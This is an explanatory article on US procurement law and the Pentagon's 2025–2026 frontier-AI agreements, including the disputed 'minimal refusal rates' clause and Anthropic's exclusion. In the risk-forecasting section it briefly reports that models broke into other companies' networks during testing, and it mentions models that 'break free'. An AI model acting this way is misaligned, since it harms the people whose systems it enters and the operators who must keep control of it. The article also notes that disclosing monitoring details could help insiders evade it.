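# Whether AI firms with government contracts, national-security access or export privileges should carry heightened obligations

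## How dealings with the state create duties for an AI firm

Companies that do business with a government usually take on duties that their private customers never ask of them. In debates about artificial intelligence, a heightened obligation is a duty that applies to a firm only because of its dealings with the state. The firms at issue are mainly frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, though some disputes also involve the chip designers that supply them. Governments now buy these developers' models, run them on classified networks, license exports of the chips they depend on and put public money into the industry.

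People disagree about whether AI firms with government contracts, national-security access or export privileges should owe the public more than other AI companies do. Some proposals would require them to publish test results, let outsiders examine their models and follow stricter conflict-of-interest rules. Critics reply that the state routinely buys software, and that extra burdens would drive away suppliers it needs. The main cases are American and date from 2025 and 2026, but much of the law behind them is older than the AI industry.

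### Four relationships with the state

A purchase contract is the most familiar relationship. The firm earns revenue and can point other buyers to a large customer, while the agency gets to use a model it would struggle to build itself. The conditions are set out in the contract's clauses, which for most federal purchases come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US federal contracts. The White House's *The Office of Federal Procurement Policy Launches Landmark Update to FAR* (2025) describes FAR's purpose as consistency, fairness and transparency in what the government buys. For commercial software, though, the seller used to set many of the conditions. Agencies traditionally took the vendor's standard licence and removed only the terms that federal law forbids, according to *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI*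 (2026), a client bulletin from the law firm Thompson Hine.

A contract binds only the parties to it. Agencies often use an AI model as part of another company's product, and the model's developer may then have no contract with the agency for that use. Government conditions can still apply to the developer through a flow-down clause, which a main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors, or through the developer's private licence with the other company.

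Access to classified systems usually comes with a contract but follows separate rules. The firm can compete for work that is closed to most rivals, and its staff learn what the military and intelligence agencies want from a model. The state can use the model on its secret data. The conditions of access come from a security agreement between the firm and the government and from the industrial security regulations behind it. A firm that breaks these conditions can lose its clearance and every contract that depends on it.

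An export licence is government permission to sell a controlled item, such as an advanced chip, to a given foreign buyer. It gives the firm a market, and gives the state some control over who acquires the technology and something to bargain with. The Commerce Department issues the licences for advanced chips and writes the conditions into them. Because the government is acting as a regulator rather than a customer, a firm that ships chips in breach of its licence has broken the law, whatever the terms of its contract with the buyer. Licence holders are more often chip designers than model developers.

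Public funding covers grants, loans, shared research costs and government shareholdings. The firm gets capital, often for projects that private investors find too risky or too slow, and the state gets research or factories it wants. The funding agreement sets the conditions, which can include a return to the taxpayer. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, the US Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) may include a clause in a research agreement that requires the recipient to pay money back as a condition of support. The department's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023) describes how its research agency, DARPA, shared the cost of a satellite-repair robot with a commercial partner and arranged to recoup what it had spent on the payload.

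One firm can have several of these relationships with the state at once, and the state has different powers over it in each. An agency that dislikes how a supplier behaves can stop buying from it, but cannot use a purchase contract to control what the supplier sells abroad. An export licence for chips does not give anyone the right to inspect a model.

### What contractors already owe

Federal contractors are required to do much that is voluntary for other companies. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct* (2021) clause, a firm must have a written code of ethics within 30 days of winning the contract and exercise due diligence to prevent and detect crime. It must also tell the agency's inspector general in writing whenever it has credible evidence that one of its executives, employees, agents or subcontractors has, in connection with the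 contract, violated the civil False Claims Act or committed a federal crime of fraud, bribery, conflict of interest or illegal gratuities. An article in the National Law Review notes that the clause is mandatory for contracts above $7.5 million that run longer than 120 days, and that it also applies to subcontracts of that size. Even below that threshold, the government can suspend a contractor under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (2020) for knowingly failing to disclose such violations, whether or not the clause is in its contract.

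Larger contractors must add a training programme, an internal control system and a hotline for anonymous reports. The clause exempts small businesses and purchases of commercial products and services from these requirements. A frontier developer that sells an agency roughly the same model it sells to everyone else would probably be exempt, leaving it with few duties beyond the written code and self-reporting.

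The self-reporting duty is also narrow, covering only crimes and false claims connected with the contract. A developer that discovers during a contract that its model gives useful help with making a pathogen does not have to report this under the clause unless such a crime or false claim is also involved.

The False Claims Act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money. The penalty is up to three times the government's loss plus a fine for each claim, and private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. The Act could therefore be used to enforce safety conditions in contracts. If a contract made payment depend on a particular safety test, and the firm knowingly billed for the work after falsely certifying that it had run the test, the firm could be liable under the Act. Congress would not need to create a new regulator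 to enforce the condition.

A firm that does classified work must also sign a security agreement and follow Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the rulebook for contractors that hold secrets. Its senior managers need clearances. The rules on foreign investment matter to AI firms because the industry raises capital all over the world. A firm must disclose foreign ownership, control or influence, and if officials judge the foreign stake a risk, it must reduce that risk. The remedies range from a board resolution that shuts the foreign investor out of classified matters to an arrangement in which cleared American citizens vote the investor's shares.

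Cybersecurity standards also apply to information that is sensitive but not secret. A Pentagon contractor that holds such information on its own computers generally has to meet NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and so must any subcontractor that receives the information. Kyzer (2026), in *Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved*, reports that contractors are still unsure what information they must protect and who is responsible for identifying it. Separate statutes forbid contractors to use certain foreign products, including Huawei telecoms equipment and Kaspersky software. Other rules cover organisational conflicts of interest, which arise when a contractor's other work could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage.

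### FAR contracts and other transaction agreements

How much of this applies to a given AI deal depends on the form of the contract. The Pentagon often buys new technology through "other transaction" agreements, a flexible form to which most of the FAR does not apply. The name comes from the statutes, which authorise "transactions" other than contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. NASA used the form first, after 1958. Congress gave the Pentagon a version for research in 1989 and one for prototypes a few years later, and successful prototypes can now go into production under the same kind of agreement. The form was meant to attract companies that found ordinary government contracting too slow, too intrusive about their costs or too demanding about rights to their intellectual property.

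*Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that Pentagon spending commitments through prototype and production agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal year 2024. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made such agreements the default for purchases on the Pentagon's software track, and in April the president ordered a preference for them across defense buying. AI models are software, so a frontier developer selling to the Pentagon is quite likely to do so under one of these agreements.

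FAR contracts and other transaction agreements differ first in their clauses. Officials insert standard clauses into a FAR contract, so a new supplier takes on conditions accumulated over decades, whether or not the negotiators considered them. In an other transaction agreement, the two sides start with what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper". A slide deck from the ACC (2025), an association of company lawyers, lists laws that, like the FAR, don't apply to these agreements, including the Competition in Contracting Act, the cost accounting standards and the statute that makes contractors certify their cost data. The FAR's ethics clause doesn't apply either, unless the negotiators add it.

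Some duties still apply because they come from statute or from the security regulations. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) notes that parties to these agreements remain subject to procurement ethics and national security requirements. They must therefore follow the rules for classified information, the cybersecurity standard for sensitive data, the bans on certain foreign products and the False Claims Act. The Procurement Integrity Act, which protects bid information and limits some job moves by procurement officials, also covers prototype and production agreements.

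Disputes also run differently under FAR contracts and other transaction agreements. Under a FAR contract, according to Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), the government can end the contract for its own convenience and order changes to the work. The contractor has protections under the Contract Disputes Act, but it must typically keep performing during the dispute, and any remedy it wins is usually money. The Act does not apply to an other transaction agreement, where each side has only the rights to terminate, demand changes or seek a remedy that it negotiated. In its guide, the Pentagon warns its negotiators that the government may need to bargain for the power to make changes unilaterally.

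An other transaction agreement can favour either the state or the firm, depending on their bargaining power. A developer with a model that the Pentagon badly wants can ask for limits on use that no standard clause contains. A developer with less leverage may give up protections that a FAR contract would have given it automatically. Duties to outsiders also depend on what the parties negotiate, because the agreement has very few conditions by default and can include almost any they accept.

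The third difference is publicity. By default, agencies must advertise ordinary federal purchases and hold competitions for them. Pentagon officials must use competition for prototype agreements "to the maximum extent" practicable, but they can choose how to find suppliers, including through white papers, demonstrations or pitch sessions. The U.S. Code also exempts certain material from forced release under the Freedom of Information Act for five years after the Pentagon receives it. The guide lists this material as proposals and their supporting documents, confidential business plans and technical information that the firm submits on a restricted basis. The list covers what a firm submits while seeking an award but does not mention the signed agreement, although other exemptions may keep parts of that agreement from the public.

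Other transaction agreements also give losing bidders less chance to force the disclosure of facts. Bidders can challenge an ordinary award before GAO or the Court of Federal Claims. The Congressional Research Service explains that, for other transaction agreements, GAO generally hears only complaints that an agency should not have used this type of agreement, and the court takes cases only where it sees a link to a procurement.

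Officials must still record prototype and production agreements in the public database of federal contracts, and any such agreement worth more than $5 million must give the head of GAO access to records. Even so, GAO has found that these agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency. Pentagon officials seem to share some of the concern. Ten of the 18 weapon programmes GAO examined planned to move from a prototype agreement to a standard contract for production, and officials said one reason was better insight into contractors' costs.

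The contrast may be shrinking, because the government is cutting back the FAR. According to the White House, the rewrite had removed more than 500 requirements by August 2025 and was expected to remove over 1,000 in total. Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), another law firm's analysis, reports that virtually all agencies had adopted interim texts by September 2026, but that eight of the twelve planned formal rulemakings were under way, with no date for final rules. A clause in the published regulation may therefore differ from the one in a contract signed this year. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* (2026) reports that one proposal would make public announcement of large awards optional. Tillipman argues that as standard rules disappear, the terms the parties negotiate matter more.

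### Duties to the buyer and duties to the public

A contractor can owe duties to the buyer, which serve the government as customer, and duties to the public, which serve people outside the contract. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which runs purchasing for much of the civilian government, issued a draft AI clause, since replaced, that would have required contractors to notify the government of a security incident within 72 hours. This duty to the buyer would have protected the agency's data and operations. An agency would create a duty to the public if it required a developer to publish the results of its pre-deployment evaluations, which test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. A hospital or a rival laboratory could then read the results without dealing with the agency.

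Most of the existing duties are of the first kind. Clearances protect the state's secrets, cybersecurity standards protect its data, and the False Claims Act protects its money. The ethics clause is a mixed case, because everyone has an interest in honest contracting, but firms send their reports to an inspector general. The government treats these reports as confidential if the firm marks them confidential, and must notify the firm before releasing them under the Freedom of Information Act. A company could meet all these requirements without publishing anything about its models.

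A duty to an elected government is partly a duty to the people who elected it, and for routine matters such as the price of office furniture, treating the two as the same is probably good enough. But an agency also has its own interests as a customer. It wants the product quickly and without refusals, and it may prefer that nobody outside learns how well the product works. Tillipman makes a related complaint about what she calls "regulation by contract", in which two parties settle questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons in a private bargain, without the public deliberation that goes into a statute. The two kinds of duty can also conflict. For example, a promise to keep a model available for every lawful request is hard to reconcile with a promise to withdraw it if outside testers find it dangerous.

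### The grounds for asking more

Three arguments for heightened obligations come up repeatedly. The argument from reciprocity is that a firm that takes public money, custom or privileges should accept conditions that benefit the public in return. The argument from dependence is that when the state relies on a handful of suppliers, a failure or refusal by any one of them becomes a risk for everybody. Tillipman cites press reports that military commanders had come to rely so heavily on Anthropic's Claude that the administration would have used government powers to keep it running. The argument from influence is that firms that advise the state can shape the rules in their own favour. The state asked for such advice in the FAR rewrite, and FedScoop's commentary *The government is asking industry to help rewrite how it buys technology* (2026) urged companies to respond.

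The argument from influence reflects a worry about regulatory capture, in which public decisions shift towards the interests of the industry they are meant to govern. Capture can occur without bribery or bad faith. Officials may depend on companies for technical knowledge, or hear from them every week and rarely from anyone else. A decision that pleases an industry is not necessarily capture, since a rule can benefit both the firms and the public. A critic alleging capture has to show that the industry's influence changed the decision and that this left the public worse off.

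## The Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements with four AI firms

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed other transaction agreements for prototypes with four frontier AI developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Each firm could earn up to $200 million over about two years for building trial versions of AI tools that the military might later buy in quantity. Hardly anyone outside the government and the firms could read the terms until September 2026, after a news organisation had sued for them.

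### What the two sides announced

OpenAI signed first, in June. The other three followed on 14 July, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) presented the four deals as one effort. The office said in its press release that it wanted "agentic" workflows, in which software carries out a series of tasks with little supervision, and that the partnerships would help the companies understand national security needs (CDAO, 2025).

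The official notice, the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), gave less detail. It describes the work in a single sentence, repeated almost word for word for each firm, as prototypes for national security challenges in "warfighting and enterprise domains". "Enterprise" is the Pentagon's word for back-office functions. The notice does not mention xAI. The third award went to AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco, which by elimination must be xAI's contracting company. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590015*, a page on a commercial site that republishes federal contract data, describes that award as "Frontier AI AIQ Prototype" and reproduces the Pentagon's notice.

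The public financial figures are also hard to interpret. The Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 to each firm at signing, against a ceiling of $200 million. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012* shows that by the end of March 2026, OpenAI's agreement had gained an extra year and its potential value had risen by one dollar. The record's description still did not mention classified networks, although OpenAI and the Pentagon had extended the work to them a month earlier.

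The companies said somewhat more, which made some subjects of their work with the Pentagon public from the start, but not the terms. OpenAI (2025) listed health care for service members, analysis of purchasing data and cyber defence as examples, and said every use had to comply with its policies. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*, a company spokesperson added that those policies prohibited developing or using weapons, and that the project could lead to a production agreement. Anthropic came closest to describing the collaboration that the documents later revealed. It said it would exchange technical insights and performance data with the Pentagon, and would use its "risk forecasting" to help defence experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI.

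The lack of a public text also hampered Congress. DefenseScoop reported that in September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dozens of questions about xAI's award, including its full scope of work. Musk had recently served in the government with access to sensitive contracting data. The Office of Senator Warren (2025) quoted a former Pentagon contracting official who said that the deal "came out of nowhere" while other companies had been under consideration for months. Warren also saw no sign that the contract limited what Musk could do with national security data, but she did not have the text, which may well contain such a limit.

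### What the released documents contain

The news outlet The Intercept obtained the text of the agreements through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, which it brought with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The documents run to more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, and cover the original agreements with all four firms and some later amendments. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes deals that go well beyond a sale of software.

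All four agreements provide for information sharing in both directions. The Pentagon can give the firms test datasets, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. The firms brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on its strategies for adopting frontier AI. Google also agreed to report on adversaries' AI tactics, in both classified and unclassified settings, and to run seminars on responsible use. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated scenario.

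Much of this is what a competent buyer would want. A developer can't adapt a model to an intelligence analyst's work without learning what the analyst does, and officials who have never trained a frontier model need someone to explain what the next one may be able to do. But the same exchange gives the four companies a say in the government's strategy for buying their products, and knowledge of its plans that other suppliers may lack. (A later section covers the conflict-of-interest rules for situations like this.) The companies also have more to gain from their position in future purchases than from the prototypes themselves. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) put the full value of OpenAI's contract at 2 percent of the annual revenue the company was then claiming.

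The released terms set up a channel for the firms to advise the Pentagon, which makes the worry about influence concrete. They are not evidence of capture, because they do not show what the firms recommended or what the Pentagon did in response.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in military conflict, told The Intercept that the papers appeared to be the first explicit account of how closely the companies and the Pentagon work together. She thought they cast doubt on the limits that the companies say they have placed on military use. She described engineers working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The contract language quoted by The Intercept is vaguer, referring to refining models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems", which could mean armed drones or driverless supply trucks. Her broader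 point that the companies and the Pentagon work closely together has better support, especially in the amendments.

The parties amended the agreements during the work, adding items for the firms to deliver. The government blacked out the descriptions of these items, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. An OpenAI amendment dated 27 February 2026, which took the company's models onto classified networks, is partly legible. In it, OpenAI agrees to place engineers with the military to help government staff install and use its system. The engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations.

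Arms makers have long sent technicians out with their equipment. This support is probably more important for a language model than for a radar, because a language model's failures are harder to recognise. An embedded engineer may also be the only person from the company who sees how the military actually uses the model. The terms for oversight presumably determine whether that engineer may report a troubling use to the company, or stop it. The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The heading could refer to human control over the model's outputs, monitoring by OpenAI or audits by the Pentagon, which would protect the public in different ways.

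The released papers on Google and xAI have no such section, but the Pentagon had not yet handed over the two firms' agreements for classified networks. The missing section therefore does not show that the firms accepted less oversight.

### The disputed clause on refusals

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon of mass destruction. Soldiers and analysts sometimes have lawful reasons to ask for things that a consumer should not get. For example, the public version of ChatGPT declines to help rank targets for drone strikes. A military customer will want a model that refuses less often, but it is difficult to settle how much less and who decides.

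The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) bases its account on a version of OpenAI's agreement numbered P00003. This version lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defines them as models for national security use with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both parties signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003 that day.

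OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the Pentagon had proposed the phrase in what appeared to be an earlier draft, and that it had agreed to remove the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase.

The Intercept, which is also suing OpenAI over copyright, has reasons for doubt. Its request excluded drafts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon at first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation. Days later, the lawyer wrote that it was not the final version and that the "correct document" would follow, but gave no date.

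The denials are specific, and officials who release hundreds of pages can easily include a wrong one. But both parties have an interest in denying the clause, and the 6 February signature needs an explanation. The parties may have signed a different text under the same number. The executed version would settle the matter. For now, outsiders can compare P00003 only with the 27 February amendment, which has the same heading on mission models and nothing legible beneath it.

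OpenAI's account establishes that the Pentagon asked for the term. It is less clear what officials meant by it, since the paper does not describe the requests that the model should stop refusing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that it probably meant "little or no safeguards". A milder reading is that the Pentagon was tired of a consumer product that refused ordinary military work. On either reading, the term is a duty to the buyer that could make it harder for OpenAI to keep a promise to the public about what its models will not do. The Pentagon is already using models of this general kind. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported early deployments of frontier models tuned for the military.

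### Who should judge the risks

The agreements also schedule "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies tell the Pentagon what dangers to expect from coming models. Khlaaf, who used to work on safety engineering at OpenAI, objects that this is a conflict of interest. A company that reports on the risks of its own products has a reason to play down those that would hurt sales. She says the firms' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and focused on risks that suit the firms, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. She also questions their competence, pointing to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. She wants the government to rely on independent assessment, and calls it a "subversion of democratic processes" to let companies decide questions of life and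 death.

The contracts' stated rationale is that frontier developers have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of the next wave of technology, so they can help the Pentagon avoid strategic surprise. It is hard to dispute that developers see that technology first. They can test a model months before release, while it is still in training, and they know which research directions have started to work. An independent tester without the same access has to start later and with less information. If the Pentagon didn't ask the developers, it would forgo the best early information available.

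The two positions are closer than they look, because a company's forecast can be useful evidence without settling the decision. In the passages The Intercept quotes from the released text, the companies "help" the Pentagon understand risks but are not given the decision, so Khlaaf's charge goes further than the documents do on this point. She can still fairly ask whether anyone checks what the companies say, because an official who has only the vendor's forecast will tend to adopt it, whatever the contract says about who decides. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, judged the Biden administration's rules on AI risk inadequate and expected that they might weaken further under President Trump. Without strong rules of its own, the government has less basis for questioning a company's opinion.

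The conflict of interest also varies with the subject. Anthropic's announcement was about how adversaries might use AI. A company has no obvious reason to reassure a customer about that threat, though it may gain from alarming one. The worry that a firm will play down risks is much stronger when the risk is that its own model will fail in the field or escape its operators' control. The break-ins that Khlaaf mentions complicate both sides' arguments. They are a reason to doubt the firms' control over their models, but the public learned of them because the firms disclosed them.

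A sensible condition would keep the forecasts and add a second opinion from someone with nothing to sell, such as an outside evaluator or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. The Pentagon could also record the forecasts and compare them with what happened a year or two later. If a firm consistently overestimated foreign threats and underestimated its own product's failures, officials would have evidence of the pattern and could discount its advice.

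### A rule for publishing AI contracts

Pentagon officials released the terms on information sharing, exercises and forecasting, which indicated that they considered this text safe to publish. Little seems to have changed since July 2025 to make it safer, and Anthropic had announced some of the subjects on its own website that month, so keeping these passages secret for more than a year protected very little.

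The case for publishing these agreements is stronger than it would be for an ordinary supply contract. If, as Tillipman argues, contracts are taking the place of statutes in military AI, these agreements partly serve as legislation, and people can ordinarily read their laws. The government also uses closed channels other than contracts. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that the administration was working out secret safety measures with the companies, and that lawmakers were attacking its strategy as "ad-hoc".

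Existing law requires slightly less disclosure than is needed. A 2021 provision, printed in the notes to *Research projects* in the U.S. Code, requires the Pentagon to publish information on individual other transaction agreements in a searchable database, unless the Secretary decides that national security makes this inappropriate. Congress told the Pentagon to collect mainly names, dates and amounts, and did not expressly include the text of the agreements. These deals were also too small to require a special notice to Congress. Apart from periodic reports, the Pentagon has to inform lawmakers about a prototype project only when it exceeds $500 million, according to the Congressional Research Service.

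Congress could extend the database rule to the agreements. For any deal involving a frontier model, the Pentagon would post the signed text within, say, 60 days, after blacking out anything properly secret. The deadline would also have to cover amendments, since the engineers, the oversight section and the move to classified networks were all added after the first signing. Posting each signed version under its number would also have made the argument over P00003 much easier to resolve.

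The threshold should count an agreement's ceiling, not just the money committed. A $5 million threshold that counted only committed money would have missed all four agreements at signing, when each stood at just under $2 million. Officials should leave section headings visible and give a reason for each redaction, so that readers at least know what kind of term is missing. They should also have to record any removal of public records. Poulson, in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*, describes how public records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts disappeared without notice. An official later justified the deletions by citing national security exceptions in the Federal Acquisition Regulation.

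The problem is likely to grow. JD Supra's *The Rise of OTA in Defense Contracting, Part 5* reports that a November 2025 memorandum from Hegseth foreshadowed mandatory use of other transaction agreements and similar forms whenever feasible. GAO found that the Pentagon does not track information that would help it judge whether these agreements work as intended. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes an October 2026 proposal that would direct the Secretary of Defense to create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance. The proposal could improve what the Pentagon knows, but it would help outsiders only if some of the reports or the underlying contracts became public.

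Publishing the agreements could slow negotiations and weaken the government's bargaining position, because each developer would see what its rivals had obtained and ask for the same. A firm might also resist a limit in public that it would accept in private, fearing that other customers would demand the same limit. Officials reasonably worry that an adversary can piece together harmless-looking details from many contracts. These are reasons to delay publication by some weeks and redact carefully, but they don't justify withholding the whole text, because terms that set out who may stop a model, or what the model may not do, matter to people outside the agreement.

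Much should stay secret, including the contents of briefings on missions and threats, test datasets built from military problems, the locations of embedded engineers and the design of classified networks. Another section of the U.S. Code, *Authority to withhold from public disclosure certain technical data*, already lets the Secretary withhold technical data with a military or space application when export law restricts it. Companies also have a fair claim to keep their prices and the performance of unreleased models from competitors, at least for a time. But the existence of the briefings and the general subject of a company's advice to the Pentagon need not be secret.

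Refusals and oversight are harder to disclose safely. A precise list of the requests a military model will refuse could show an enemy how to trigger a refusal at a bad moment, and a description of the monitoring software could show an insider how to evade it. The Pentagon could withhold both and still publish a general standard for refusals, name the office responsible for checking the system, and disclose whether the company can see how the military uses its model or suspend that use.

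## The exclusion of Anthropic and the dispute over "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to stop accepting vendors' own limits on military uses of AI. Anthropic insisted on keeping two such limits, and within eight weeks Hegseth had excluded the company from the Pentagon's supply chain. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on his actions. Their disagreement matters to every AI developer that sells to the military because it concerns whether a supplier can keep its own conditions once its product is in use.

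### From the January memo to the March designation

Hegseth's memo set out an AI strategy for the whole department. It gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. Under that term the government may use a model for whatever the law permits, whatever the vendor's policy says. Tillipman points out that Hegseth's instructions went beyond contract wording. He also told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which could cover the refusals and filters that a developer builds into the model. He accepted some danger as the price of speed, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the degree to which a model does what people intend.)

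The Pentagon had already made this demand of Anthropic. The fullest account of the negotiations is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), where Judge Rita Lin relied mostly on undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon discussed putting it on GenAI.mil, a departmental AI platform, and asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both bans had always been in its terms for Pentagon work, including when the department cleared the company for top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting and when it signed the July 2025 prototype agreement.

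Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two bans on different grounds. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake would do. A better model could remove that objection, but it would worsen the problem he saw with surveillance, which was that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address.

Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March. On 24 February he met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier on security grounds. He might instead invoke the Defense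 Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later remarked that the second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with designating it a supply-chain risk.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate the company, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with it.

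Michael wrote a four-page risk memo afterwards, dated 2 March, and on 3 March Hegseth made the formal determinations under two statutes. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

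OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post, and in May the Pentagon reached agreements with other firms for AI on its classified networks. These deals reduced the Pentagon's dependence on Claude and therefore Anthropic's bargaining power. They also showed other developers that a firm that holds out over a contract term can be replaced within months.

### How OpenAI's terms differ from Anthropic's

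OpenAI's published terms allow any lawful use, but tie the most sensitive uses to existing law and policy on autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance, intelligence oversight and the military's role in law enforcement. OpenAI said the contract refers to these rules "as they exist today". It negotiated the deal in a few days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted OpenAI. By 2 March Altman had posted amendments.

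The main amendment bars the Pentagon, "consistent with applicable laws", from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals. The company also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

Anthropic wanted an explicit prohibition on mass surveillance of Americans, whether or not the law allowed it. Both approaches rule out plainly illegal uses, but they can differ when the government believes that a troubling use is lawful. Suppose an agency buys the location records of millions of Americans from a data broker, and its lawyers conclude that it needs no warrant. Using an AI model to build profiles from the records would very likely breach Anthropic's prohibition. Whether it would breach OpenAI's terms depends on how one reads two phrases.

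"Consistent with applicable laws" could reinforce the ban, or it could limit the ban to what the law already forbids. Tillipman thinks the rest of the disclosed language favours the second reading, in which the phrase refers to legal authorities that the Pentagon itself interprets. On that reading, the agency in the example has not broken any promise to OpenAI, because its own lawyers have already decided that the project is legal. OpenAI could dispute their interpretation of surveillance law, but the government would keep using the model during the dispute.

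The word "intentionally" narrows the promise further. An analyst might run the model over intercepted foreign messages and get back a list of the Americans who appear in them, with their contacts and habits. If the ban covers only deliberate monitoring of Americans, the Pentagon can call the list an incidental product of foreign intelligence work. OpenAI would then have to prove what the analyst intended, probably from records that the Pentagon holds. Tillipman suggests defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results, or setting up procedures for handling such results. Either change would make the promise much easier to enforce while still allowing the military to collect foreign intelligence.

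Anthropic compares less favourably on technical control. OpenAI says that its models run only in the cloud, that it controls access and monitoring, and that it can run and update classifiers (programs that detect forbidden uses). If these protections, which it calls its "safety stack", work as described, OpenAI could block a misuse while it was happening, which a contract clause alone cannot do. Anthropic's restrictions on Pentagon work were clearer but purely contractual. It could not enforce them technically or see what the military asked Claude to do.

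OpenAI's control may not last, however. The published terms leave open which provision prevails if the safety stack blocks something lawful, and Hegseth's memo strongly suggests he would want the block removed. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped having the best models would encourage the government to tolerate a safety stack that annoyed it, and he expected at least one rival, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. By his account, then, the safety stack's protection depends partly on OpenAI staying ahead of less demanding competitors.

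### Tillipman's case against governing by contract

Tillipman argues that procurement contracts, however well drafted, cannot substitute for public law. A contractor usually gets its remedy after a breach has occurred. If a developer discovers that an agency has used its model for forbidden surveillance, it may be able to claim a breach or end the agreement, but the surveillance has already happened. Termination also withdraws the whole system without correcting the particular misuse, and it may not be possible when commanders depend on the model, as they did on Claude.

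Tillipman also objects to who is making the rules. OpenAI and the government changed their surveillance clause within days because of a public backlash, and officials and researchers debated the new wording on social media. The amendment may have been an improvement, but the two parties could weaken it as quickly as they adopted it. The Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes bind the government regardless of any contract, but how they apply to new AI capabilities is unsettled, and Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to decide that.

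Congress has not decided this question, and until it does, a contract may contain the only specific limit, so a developer has good reason to ask for one. An explicit clause can at least bring a disagreement into the open before the disputed use begins, as happened here. But contracts are not a good substitute for legislation, because Amodei and Altman are also unelected and a company can trade away its limits when its finances or leadership change.

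### The government's case

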